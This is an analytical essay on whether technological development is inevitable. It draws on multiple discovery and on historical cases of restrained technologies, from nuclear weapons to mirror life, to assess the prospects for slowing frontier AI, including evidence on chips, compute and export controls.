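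None of these counts can include discoveries that nobody made. Suppose many people each have a small, independent chance of making a discovery, and on average one of them succeeds. The number of discoverers then follows a Poisson distribution, the model Merton used. Two or more people make 26% of the possible discoveries, one person makes 37%, and nobody makes the other 37%. Among the discoveries that somebody makes, 42% are multiples, which is close to Potter's 38%. So people could make many multiple discoveries and still miss more than a third of what they could have found in the same period. The true share missed could be smaller, because news of a success stops rivals who would have succeeded too. It could also be larger, because Li and colleagues found that the real distribution has a longer tail than Merton's model predicts, with a few problems attracting many discoverers.

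### The examples in the Mechanize essay

Barnett and colleagues use cases to argue that people discover technologies in a largely fixed order. Aluminium is the clearest case. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found that they could extract the metal by dissolving aluminium oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. Both drew on chemistry that Henri Sainte-Claire Deville had published in the 1850s, and dynamos had recently made electricity much cheaper.

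The jet engine is a slightly less clear example. Barnett and colleagues date Hans von Ohain's first engine run to March 1937 and Frank Whittle's to April, while Potter gives 1938 and 1939. Whittle had also patented his design several years earlier, which makes it harder to be sure that von Ohain worked independently. In any case, both men were designing for countries that wanted faster aircraft.

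Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both went to the patent office about the telephone on 14 February 1876. But Gray's lawyer filed a caveat, a notice of an unfinished invention, and Bell did not transmit intelligible speech until the following month. Potter was unsure whether to class Gray's work as a serious effort or only as an earlier description. Both men had come to the telephone while working on the same commercial problem of how to send several telegraph messages along one wire.

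These cases make it very likely that the world would have had aluminium, jets and telephones without Hall, Whittle or Bell. They are weaker evidence that separate societies would have followed the same path, because each pair of inventors shared a body of science and a market. Research diverges when communication breaks down. Clancy describes a study which found that, during the First World War, the share of citations going to enemy scientists fell by 85% and the two sides' paper titles grew less alike each year. During the Cold War, American mathematicians did much less work than expected in some fields that flourished in the Soviet Union. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for twenty years before he learned that Soviet researchers had worked extensively on such problems.

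Comparing Aztec and Spanish society largely avoids the problem of shared knowledge. Barnett and colleagues note that after more than 10,000 years of separation, both had irrigated farming, cities on a grid, money, monumental buildings, tax officials, hereditary nobles and a monarch. This is perhaps the strongest evidence for convergence, although they overstate it. Spain's zero came from India by way of the Islamic world. They describe the Aztec army as a standing professional force, but specialists usually describe Aztec armies as mostly commoners called up for a campaign. The comparison also leaves out iron tools, ocean-going ships and guns, which only the Spanish had. Convergence can also be very slow. Writing appeared in Mesoamerica more than two thousand years after it appeared in Mesopotamia. The parallels support a claim about what large farming societies eventually develop, but not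 a claim about what will be developed within decades.

The essay's last example is how soon GPT-4 followed the computing power needed to train it. Barnett and colleagues infer from Nvidia's revenue, without giving the calculation, that enough computing power to train a model at GPT-4's level existed only from about 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. The real gap may have been shorter, because an equally capable model would probably have needed more computing power with the methods of 2020. But the gap also depended on particular decisions. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the essay, the entrepreneur Luke Drago points out that Google published the transformer, the design behind GPT-4, when this was not the most profitable choice, and that OpenAI began as a non-profit funded by donors who expected no return. We cannot tell from one short gap how long the wait would have been if those decisions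 had been different.

### Unused, lost and late inventions

Drago's main counter-example is the wheel. Mesoamerican craftsmen put wheels on small figures, usually described as toys, but archaeologists have found no carts. The usual explanation is that the region had no animals to pull them. Drago rejects this because people could have pushed handcarts and because the Incas had llamas but used no wheels. The llama argument is weak, because the Incas lived far to the south, in the Andes, where archaeologists have found no wheels from before the Spanish conquest. Neither region had both the wheel and an animal to pull a cart. The handcart argument is better, though Europe had carts for thousands of years before wheelbarrows became common there in the Middle Ages. The figures suggest that people invented the wheel at least twice, contrary to Ogburn, but the Mesoamerican wheel remained a curiosity,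 like Hero's steam device.

Societies can also lose technologies they already have. The Antikythera mechanism, a geared Greek device from about the second century BC, tracked the Sun and Moon and predicted eclipses. Drago says that nobody built anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century. That seems right, but the craft of making geared devices did not disappear altogether. A Byzantine sundial with a geared calendar survives from about the sixth century, and the scholar al-Biruni described a similar device around the year 1000.

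He also says that builders lost Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years, which is too strong. Vitruvius's description of mortar made with volcanic ash survived, and John Smeaton used Italian volcanic ash in the Eddystone lighthouse in the 1750s. Researchers have learned only recently why the Roman material lasts so well. The Greek and Roman cases show that technical knowledge can shrink, but a society with printing and worldwide trade is much less likely to lose an important technique.

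Other inventions came long after they were feasible. In a later study, which (Roughly) Daily excerpts, Potter asked the AI model Claude to estimate when each of 166 major inventions first became plausible to make and when it became straightforward. For 64% of the inventions, the plausible date was no more than 50 years before the actual date. But 18% had an average gap of over a century, and eight had a gap of over a thousand years. Some of the late inventions had lacked a use, as barbed wire did before ranchers enclosed huge areas of land. Others, such as the safety pin, seem to have been useful all along, and Potter suspects that nobody had thought of them earlier.

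Potter doesn't vouch for the accuracy of these dates. The safety pin, for example, works in much the same way as the brooches people used to fasten their clothes in the Bronze Age. Still, the trend supports Barnett and colleagues. All 60 inventions made after 1900 were made within 50 years after they became straightforward, and three-quarters were made within ten. Electronic inventions had the shortest waits. This is good evidence that people now quickly build the important things they want, but the sample again includes only inventions that somebody eventually made.

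Someone could answer each of these counter-examples by saying that the technology arrived eventually, as wheeled vehicles did in Mexico. Drago objects that this makes the theory unfalsifiable and confuses invention with diffusion, because the Spanish brought the carts. He makes a similar objection to the narrower claim that societies cannot forgo a technology with an overwhelming advantage. The claim is circular if the only sign of such an advantage is that somebody built the technology. This objection is fair for past inventions but less fair for AI, because Barnett and colleagues say in advance that the advantage would be machines that can do any job.

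### Replacing an inventor and stopping everyone

Suppose that ten teams are working on an important invention and that together they have a 10% chance a year of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds within twenty years is 88%. If one team gives up, the chance falls only to 85%. If all ten obey a law against the work, they have no chance of succeeding for as long as they obey it. Multiple discovery is evidence about what happens when one team drops out. Gray's work shows that Americans did not need Bell to have a telephone, but we can't infer from it what would have happened if Congress and other governments had banned telephones. The inventors in these studies were free to try, and many expected a reward for succeeding. To judge whether a society or a coalition of states can abstain, we need to look at the history of deliberate bans and moratoria.

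Inventors have also become easier to find. Hall produced his first aluminium in a woodshed in Ohio, and no government could have monitored every such workshop. Training frontier AI now takes large data centres, so there are fewer potential inventors to persuade or stop, at least until the cost of training falls.

### Rival readings of the same history

Fisher and Severini argue that disagreements about the future of AI are mostly disagreements about the history of technology. They identify three questions that every forecaster must answer, openly or not. Can intelligence be non-biological, and would we recognize it? How far ahead can anyone sensibly predict? Will innovation accelerate, stay steady or stagnate? They think none of the answers can be scientifically proven.

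The disagreement between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis illustrates the third question. Both accept that a single technology follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. Kurzweil thinks that each technology gives way to a steeper successor, so that progress as a whole is exponential, and he extends this pattern back to the Big Bang. Modis thinks that overall progress will level off too. Since an exponential curve and the first half of an S-curve look much alike, it is hard to tell from past data who is right. Neither approach has a reliable record. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, who had started from the doubling rate of coal extraction, expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72%, but it has since passed 90%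 in the United States.

Economists who look at decades instead of cosmic history find that research is becoming less productive. One study that Fisher and Severini cite estimates that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so each advance takes more effort than the last. Forecasters can thus use the same record to predict acceleration or stagnation, depending on what they measure and where they start.

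Barnett and Drago disagree in a similar way. Both accept that inventors often converge and that some societies did without useful inventions. Barnett and colleagues treat convergence as the rule and the exceptions as delays, while Drago treats the exceptions as evidence of choice. But Fisher and Severini go too far in treating the whole dispute as one that evidence cannot settle. The economist Daron Acemoglu, whom they quote, argued in 2024 that where there is no good information about the desired outcome, AI mostly has to learn from what people do and so will not outperform them. Experiments could test this claim about how machines learn, though with difficulty in fields such as management, where results are hard to measure. The history of steam or aluminium is of little help in testing it.

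## Case histories of technologies that were held back

Two research projects motivated by questions about AI have collected cases in which people banned, delayed or abandoned technologies that looked valuable.

### Two collections of cases

AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, runs the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for cases where someone had reason to expect a substantial gain from a technology but held back because of harms that would not have fallen directly on them. This excludes technologies that nobody wanted and technologies that would have hurt their owners. The group finds candidates by brainstorming, asking people and searching related work. Its list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, contains three cases it has investigated and about a dozen it has not, such as chlorofluorocarbons, airships and the use of nuclear explosions in construction.

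Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, uses a much looser rule, counting any delay, restraint or abandonment, whatever its cause. His longlist has about 160 candidates. He sorts the decisions into unilateral, coordinated and externally imposed, and subjectively rates how strong the restraint was and how well each case transfers to AGI. His essay introducing the project, *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), describes a sample of the cases. People had been weaving for five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733. English investors neglected mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb with a yield of 10 gigatons, about 670,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, but nobody built it.

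Only some of these cases bear on the inevitability claim. The flying shuttle, like the safety pin, came late, but as far as anyone knows, nobody had decided against it. Other cases rest on doubtful history. In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg warns that there is little evidence for the comprehensive Ottoman ban on printing that many writers cite. Maas's example of a 250-year ban on firearms in Tokugawa Japan also calls for caution, because the rulers restricted guns without abolishing them and many villagers kept them to protect crops.

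Both projects also chose their cases because restraint had occurred, so, like the lists of multiples, they show that something can happen but not how often. Maas thinks we undercount restraint because failures of arms control are better remembered than weapons that nobody built. That seems right, but there is also an opposite bias, because a proposal that nobody tested can look far more promising than it would have proved to be.

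### Solar geoengineering

No country has attempted solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting a little sunlight back into space, most likely off fine particles sprayed into the stratosphere. In AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger estimates that it would have direct costs of $1–10 billion a year and be worth $1–10 trillion a year to the world by mid-century.

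Opponents stopped solar geoengineering at the research stage. Before 2006, a taboo limited the literature to one or two papers a year. Paul Crutzen, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, broke the taboo that year, and by 2009 researchers were publishing more than 50 papers a year. Researchers planned two outdoor experiments between 2010 and 2023, but neither took place. Most climate scientists opposed the idea, public funders rarely paid for it, and environmental groups campaigned against each proposal. Governments would not deploy the technology without experiments to establish its risks, and opponents resisted the experiments partly because nobody had shown the technology to be safe.

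The trillions overstate the temptation because no single actor would receive them. Heninger puts the net gain to a large country at around $10 billion a year, and a coastal city could protect itself with levees for about the same amount or less. He also assumes the risks are much smaller than those of unchecked warming. Tang and Kemp (2024), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, are much less confident and warn that unforeseen consequences could be dramatic. If governments held back because they feared for their own countries, they were being prudent rather than resisting a temptation.

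The restraint has since weakened, and so far it looks like a delay rather than a permanent halt. Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley's Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet's Thermostat* recounts how a start-up called Make Sunsets released balloons filled with sulphur dioxide over Baja California in April 2022. The quantities were far too small to affect the climate. In 2025 a British government agency agreed to fund small outdoor experiments.

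### Nuclear power

Countries with similar knowledge and needs made very different decisions about nuclear power. France, which had little oil, committed to nuclear power after the 1973 oil crisis and now gets about 70% of its electricity from reactors. Italy voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and had closed all four of its plants by 1990. A later government planned new plants, but 94% of voters rejected them in a referendum soon after the 2011 Fukushima accident. Germany also decided to phase out nuclear power after Fukushima, and it shut its last plants in April 2023.

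The United States never decided to stop building nuclear reactors, but regulators kept adding safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. According to AI Impacts, reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Heninger is unsure whether activists intended the delays and higher costs or the regulator had no reason to care if anybody built a plant.

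To estimate what Americans gave up, he supposes that new reactors, built under rules that made nuclear power $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal, supplied a fifth of their electricity, or about 800 million megawatt-hours a year. If the reactors replaced coal, they would save about $16 billion and prevent about 20,000 deaths from air pollution each year. If they replaced natural gas instead, they would save little money and prevent about 2,000 deaths a year. For Germany, he cites a study which found that closing half its reactors cost $3.4 billion and caused 1,100 early deaths a year, against a benefit of $0.2 billion from less waste and a lower risk of accidents.

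Voters in Italy and Germany accepted these large costs knowingly enough that the outcome was no accident. But the world as a whole did not give up nuclear power. Any country that changed its mind could buy a reactor from one that had kept building them, and Italy may still do so. Coda Story reports that Italy's present government argues that technology and geopolitics have changed radically since the referendums.

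### Human challenge trials

In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers vaccinate thousands of volunteers and wait to see who catches the disease. In a human challenge trial, they deliberately infect a much smaller number and get results in about two months. An advocacy group found 38,000 people willing to take part in such trials for COVID-19. Researchers ran one, but only after regulators had approved several vaccines tested in ordinary trials.

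AI Impacts attributes the delay mainly to institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on human subjects. A board attracts blame if it approves a study that goes badly and gets little credit for one that goes well, so it has an incentive to be cautious. Heninger estimates that challenge trials could have brought vaccines forward by two months. If the pandemic had been two months shorter, the United States would have saved $0.8–1.8 trillion and 90,000–110,000 lives. A second method, which compares deaths before and after vaccination began, gives an estimate of only about 20,000 lives saved.

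Even the two-month estimate is doubtful, because it assumes that researchers could have finished their preparations by July 2020, yet Heninger also reports that preparing a challenge trial takes at least eight months. If preparations had begun in January 2020, when scientists published the virus's genome, they would have ended in September and the trial in November, the month Pfizer reported its results anyway. Ethical caution surely slowed challenge trials, but the harm may have been much smaller than the headline figures suggest.

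*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) gives a better example of harmful medical caution. It notes that the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* summarizes the three cases and identifies a process that can make restraint last. Technologies usually become cheaper as people build more of them. Limits on deployment therefore slow development, and the technology stays expensive and hard to trust, which makes it easier to keep limiting. Nuclear power followed this pattern after about 1970. AI Impacts is very uncertain whether AI would do the same, because developers may be able to make dangerous systems more capable without releasing them.

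### Cloning and heritable gene editing

Researchers in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1996. Most countries soon condemned or banned the cloning of human beings, and thirty years later there is no confirmed case of a cloned child. Grace counts human cloning as a valuable technology that countries have barely pursued, even though it might have made them more competitive and they never explicitly coordinated. Sandberg's explanation is simpler, that hardly anyone wants it. The method was also inefficient, since Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts.

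Editing the genes of embryos, which changes what their descendants inherit, has more obvious uses. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at chosen places. He was trying to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, partly because doctors already had safer ways to keep a father's HIV from reaching his children. In 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison.

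Sandberg cites He's experiment as support for the completion conjecture. It does show that a norm held by almost everyone in a field cannot stop one determined person with ordinary laboratory equipment, which is an example of the unilateralist's curse. But other laboratories did not race to catch up, and China tightened its law. How much one breach matters also depends on the technology. A few edited children have little effect on the rest of the world, but a single uncontrolled superintelligence might change it greatly.

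In the 1970s, geneticists suspended some experiments that combined DNA from different species. After meeting at Asilomar, California, in 1975, they resumed under guidelines that still forbade certain work. The pause was short, and a large biotechnology industry followed. The restraint changed how people developed the technology but did not keep it from arriving.

### Mirror life

The most recent attempt concerns mirror bacteria, which no one has yet made. Many of the molecules of life can take either of two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, and all known organisms use the same forms of the main ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems might fail to fight it, and the viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might fail too, so it could spread through people, crops and wildlife.

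The European Union, the United States and China all funded work towards mirror life, in some cases as late as 2019. But no group is now known to be trying to make a mirror organism, according to Tom Ireland's *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026). Some of the people best placed to succeed have stopped. The biologist Kate Adamala was working on a mirror cell until she studied the risks, and Common Dreams reports that she then changed course and joined the scientists who published a warning in December 2024. *Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, reports that several American funders have since ruled out paying for attempts to create mirror life.

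This is encouraging, but it is an easy case so far. Drug researchers want mirror molecules, which may last longer in the body, but they can make these without making a living cell, so few people lose much by giving up the organism. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026), published by the research organisation RAND, estimates that the technology is 10 to 30 years away, so nobody has yet had to give up something they could already build.

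The difficulty will come from related research. Biologists have already built mirror enzymes that copy mirror DNA, and others are trying to assemble ordinary cells from scratch. In March 2026 the scientific advisory board of the United Nations warned that continued progress could make mirror life cheaper to create and allow more people to try. As in Bostrom's sandbox analogy, work in neighbouring fields can bring a technology closer even if nobody pursues it directly. Banning only the organism might come too late, but banning everything that leads to it would stop useful medicine. In *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, Evans, Callender and colleagues (2025) argue that the debate should move from an outright ban to managing these precursor technologies.

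### Nuclear weapons

Barnett and colleagues would give these cases little weight. They argue that a society can easily restrain a technology when something else works about as well, and that the "true test" is a technology with unique and irreplaceable capabilities. Their example is nuclear weapons, which many countries developed despite international efforts to stop them.

About two-thirds of the states that explored building nuclear weapons, the most powerful weapons ever made, never acquired them. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) counts 31 states that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme. Of these, 16 or 17 launched one (summaries of the paper differ) and ten acquired weapons they could deliver. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them around 1990. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads left on their territory. In 1963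 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but nine have it today.

Deliberate efforts helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States protected some allies and threatened others, suppliers restricted the sale of sensitive equipment, and inspectors checked civilian plants under the non-proliferation treaty of 1968. Sandberg stresses that governments could not keep the general secrets of the bomb but could restrict the materials and key components, and that political pressure did more than law. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* argues that policymakers expected civilian nuclear programmes to spread the bomb, acted on that fear, and so partly prevented what they had predicted.

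For the inevitability claim, however, the first country to build a bomb matters more than the tenth, and nobody stopped the first. The United States began its programme largely because it feared that Germany would build a bomb first, but it continued after it became clear in late 1944 that Germany had no serious bomb project. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left the project on grounds of conscience. Physicists had discovered fission as war approached, and it is hard to see who could then have stopped every great power from trying to build a bomb. A regime that limits the number of builders to nine has failed if one is enough, as may be the case with superintelligence.

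Sweden, Japan and West Germany are better evidence against Dafoe's theory of competition, since they refused a decisive weapon, the nuclear bomb, and became rich. Japan and West Germany had American protection as a substitute for a bomb of their own, and Sweden could hope to benefit from that protection informally. This explains their choice but limits its value as a precedent, because the protection depended on another country having the bomb.

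### Biological weapons

Biological weapons are a harder test of agreements, because a programme is much easier to hide. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, when his government already had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for germs. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 then banned the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons, but had no inspection system.

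The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention, signed it and secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, whose deaths the authorities blamed on bad meat. Western governments had suspicions but little proof until a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Russia admitted the programme in 1992. AI Impacts uses the Soviet programme as the best example of a government hiding work that others would have publicly condemned.

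The episode weakens the case for relying on an AI treaty without verification. It also counts against the view that if one country cheats, all the others will resume the race. The United States suspected the Soviet Union for years but did not restart its own offensive programme, and the Soviet Union gained no visible advantage from its programme. Sandberg thinks the taboo still seems to limit the spread of biological weapons, though he expects the risk to grow. He finds restraint fairly effective where inspectors exist, as they do for chemical weapons, but far from complete, since some states have acquired and used chemical weapons.

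Some bans succeeded because states gave up little by accepting them. A 1977 convention banned military weather modification, which the United States had tried by seeding clouds during the Vietnam War, but the method was unreliable and nobody has yet made it useful. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is a slightly stronger example of restraint. The Red Cross welcomed it as the first ban since 1868 on a weapon of military interest before its use in battle. But armies seem to have had little interest in blinding lasers, and they still developed lasers that dazzle.

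### British machinery and American encryption

Barnett and colleagues give two further examples in which governments lost control of a valuable technology. In one, Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, and smugglers carried the designs abroad. Parliament had restricted exports of cotton machinery since 1774 and forbidden skilled workers to emigrate even earlier, though Barnett and colleagues date the laws to the early nineteenth century. Samuel Slater, who had managed work in an English cotton mill, memorized the design, went to the United States in 1789 and soon had a mill running in Rhode Island. Britain repealed the last of the machinery bans in 1843, when several rivals were already industrializing.

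In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. It also promoted the Clipper chip, which would have scrambled telephone calls while allowing officials to obtain a key. Investigators pursued Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, for three years but never charged him. The Clipper chip failed quickly, but most of the export limits lasted until 2000, and until then many foreign customers received software with deliberately weak keys. Barnett and colleagues incorrectly write that the government prosecuted developers and that the whole effort collapsed within five years. Sandberg argues that the export limits eventually failed because anyone could copy code across borders and online trade was growing.

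Britain used its machines as hard as it could while trying to keep others from having them, and American agencies likewise kept strong encryption for themselves, so neither government was practising the kind of restraint at issue here. Foreigners could see what they were missing. Such a monopoly gives every outsider a reason to break it, whereas the benefits of breaking a ban are less visible when the countries that impose it also obey it. These two cases are therefore strong evidence against the hope that one country could keep advanced AI to itself for long, but much weaker evidence about whether all the leading countries could agree to wait.

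### Whether these technologies were really tempting

A defender of inevitability can accept all of these cases and still argue that none of the technologies was truly tempting. The availability of substitutes partly supports this argument. Italy burned gas and bought electricity from France, ordinary trials delivered the COVID-19 vaccines, and American allies could rely on American nuclear weapons. The argument is weaker for solar geoengineering, because the alternative, a rapid end to fossil fuels, would cost far more.

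Policy also helps create substitutes. When governments agreed in 1987 to cut ozone-destroying chlorofluorocarbons by about half before the end of the century, manufacturers still lacked good replacements for some uses, and the coming limits gave them a strong reason to find some. Subsidies for renewable energy had a similar purpose. Whether AI has substitutes depends largely on whose needs we consider. Narrow systems that design drugs may give patients most of what they want. But if Barnett and colleagues are right about the economics, an employer who wants to replace an entire workforce will find no substitute for more general systems.

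AI Impacts gives most weight to a different doubt, about who could have captured the gains. Cheaper, cleaner electricity saves lives across the country, but the company that builds the reactor isn't paid for saving them. Pfizer and Moderna could probably have earned billions by finishing their vaccines two months sooner, a small share of the trillions supposedly at stake. This objection weakens all three investigated cases as evidence about AI, because AI companies charge customers directly for what their systems do.

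One generation without human cloning is also weak evidence that it can be held back for good, because, according to Barnett and colleagues, cloning would take many decades, if not centuries, to give a country any competitive advantage. If somebody had a 2% chance of producing a cloned child in any year, the chance of seeing none in thirty years would be about 55%, but the chance of at least one within a century would be 87%. Thirty years without a cloned child are good evidence only against a much higher rate, such as 10% a year, at which the chance of seeing none is about 4%.

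The same calculation limits what defenders of inevitability can claim. The record is long enough to prove that restraint can last for thirty years, even if it is too short to prove that restraint lasts forever. Someone who claims that nothing can hold AI back for even ten years therefore cannot dismiss the record as too short.

Some of Maas's cases may have no moral or political cause. He suggests that early electric cars, which once had as large a share of the American market as petrol cars, declined because buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and more suitable for touring. Batteries are a more likely cause. They were heavy and held only a small fraction of the energy in a tank of petrol, so electric cars could not go far. The two explanations overlap, since the short range was one reason people thought of electric cars as vehicles for women making trips in town. But a change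 in attitudes would not have made the batteries much lighter. Cost and technical problems also did much to end American work on nuclear-powered aircraft. These are cases of failed engineering, and including them makes restraint look more common than it was.

### What would count against the claim

Maas replies that when a state gives up a promising technology, people tend to conclude afterwards that it was never viable and that the state would have raced for it otherwise. If every abandoned technology is judged in hindsight to have been useless, replaceable or unimportant, nothing could ever count as restraint. Drago's objection about circularity concerned past inventions, but it applies with more force here because we rarely learn what an abandoned technology could have done.

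The remedy is to judge how tempting a technology was by what people believed at the time. By that standard, Teller's giant bomb was not very tempting, since generals already had warheads large enough to destroy any city. Nuclear weapons in 1960 were very tempting, because governments thought them decisive. Many governments could have built them, yet most did not. Anyone who now says that those governments never really needed the bomb is using hindsight in the way Maas describes.

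Barnett and colleagues make the falsifiable claim that efforts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". A counterexample would be a technology that several governments believed would give them such an advantage and could have built, that had no substitute, and that all of them chose not to build. None of the cases here meets every condition. Mirror life and cloning offered no quick advantage, and some governments did build nuclear weapons.

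That does support their argument, but the sample is very small. Technologies with quick, overwhelming and irreplaceable advantages are rare, and in most of the examples nobody attempted a general ban before the first success. Serious international talks on controlling nuclear weapons began only in 1946, after Hiroshima. Export bans on machinery and encryption started when the technology was already in use. These cases therefore suggest that late attempts to take back a decisive technology usually fail, but they provide almost no evidence about early attempts by all the capable parties to avoid one.

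### How AI compares

Sandberg infers from his own list that bans tend to work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, few people want it, and one authority can decide and enforce. They tend to fail when small groups can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, the incentives are strong, and many parties are involved. He adds that none of the bans was completely effective, and that research and commerce are easier to stop than the technology itself because scientists and companies usually want to stay within the law.

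The table shows how the main cases fare on similar tests. The entries are rough judgements. "Advantage" means what one country or company could expect to gain for itself.

| Technology | Advantage | Substitutes | Detection | Capable actors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar geoengineering | Moderate | Costly | Easy at scale | Many states | Delay |
| Nuclear power | Moderate | Good | Easy | Dozens of states | Limited use, abandonment in some countries |
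| Challenge trials | Moderate | Good | Easy | Many | Limited use |
| Human cloning | Small | Good | Hard | Many laboratories | Abandonment so far |
| Heritable gene editing | Small so far | Good for most uses | Hard | Many laboratories | Delay, with a breach in 2018 |
| Mirror life | Small | Good | Hard | None yet | Abandonment so far |
| Nuclear weapons | Very large | Allies' protection | Fairly easy | About 30 states | Limited spread |
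| Biological weapons | Uncertain | Nuclear weapons | Hard | Many states | Open abandonment, secret breaches |
| British machinery | Large | Poor | Hard | Few at first | Short delay abroad |
| Strong encryption | Large | Poor | Very hard | Anyone with a computer | Short delay abroad |

Like nuclear weapons, AI is expected to give a large advantage and requires large facilities that are hard to hide, which keeps the number of capable actors small for now. But the finished model resembles encryption because it is a file. A thief can copy it, and nobody can recall every copy. The purpose of a data centre is also harder to identify than that of a uranium plant. AI Impacts points out that a data centre training a dangerous model may look much like one updating a search engine.

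Maas lists several features that helped past restraint and are weak or absent in AI. Developers of the abandoned technologies often faced long development with an uncertain reward and nothing to sell in the meantime, whereas AI companies earn money from each new model before they build the next. A single institution often controlled the whole effort and could end it with one decision. In some cases the public was already hostile. Governments also saved money by giving up their bomb programmes, but a government that halted frontier AI would be asking its companies to give up a growing business.

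Limits on AI may also have to work better than past limits on technology did. AI Impacts notes that the risks of most earlier technologies grew with the amount people built, so halving the number of reactors roughly halved the danger. If a single AI system could endanger everyone, a regime as effective as the one that limited nuclear power would not be enough. An adequate regime would have to resemble one that the great powers might have created for nuclear technology in 1938, before anyone knew how to build a bomb.

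## Evidence from AI development since 2023

Whether governments could create such a regime for AI depends partly on how many developers they would have to restrain. In the earlier illustration, a group of 20 developers was almost certain to build the technology within ten years, but a group of three was not. Chip sales, satellite images and test scores now make a rough count possible. Several attempts to slow AI down since 2023 also provide more direct evidence than the history of reactors and vaccines.

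### Who can build frontier AI

Perhaps a dozen companies, almost all American or Chinese, train models at or near the frontier, and their best models are close in capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) placed 179 models on one scale of capability by combining their scores on 38 tests. The ten best models lay within about 0.2 units of one another while the frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year, so the tenth was only four or five months behind the first. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that in 2026 the American companies are usually a few months apart at most, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A company that stopped alone would therefore delay the frontier very little.

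Newcomers would find it much harder to join. According to Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026), training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialized chips. (He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, and is not the Barnett of the Mechanize essay.) A few plants make virtually all of the best chips, and they depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and for the lithography machines that print the circuits. New ways of making chips have taken decades to mature.

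Few organizations could afford the data centres either. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon spent about $410 billion on capital investment in 2025, and Tom's Hardware forecast a 77% rise for 2026 in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). But the companies that train frontier models do not own or use all of this capacity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates the world's AI computing power at about 20 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on a 2022 Nvidia chip. Some of the companies that hold the rest could presumably train a frontier model if they hired the right people, so there are more potential builders than current ones.

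China has several developers near the frontier, and it is short of chips rather than electricity. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) count over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China, against 56 in the United States. The gap in chips is far wider. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make a quarter as many chips as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's main chip that year has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's. Huawei would therefore produce roughly a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, and Somala and Bye expect it to stay about four years behind until 2030.

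Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated the computing capacity of one of China's largest data centres. They estimated its power capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, and used sales figures to infer which chips it probably contains. They put its computing capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of that of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The margin of error is wide, but even the top of their range, 141,000, is about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

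American export controls are a major cause of this shortage, so a government can evidently hold back a rival's hardware for years. The controls have been less successful at holding back Chinese models. Chinese companies rent chips in other countries, and ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports that this rented capacity equals about a million H100s in 2026, more than twelve times the capacity at Horinger, and may reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) describes two other channels, smuggled chips and distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's outputs. It also describes how the American government and laboratories acted against all three channels in November 2026. It is too early to know how well this will work.

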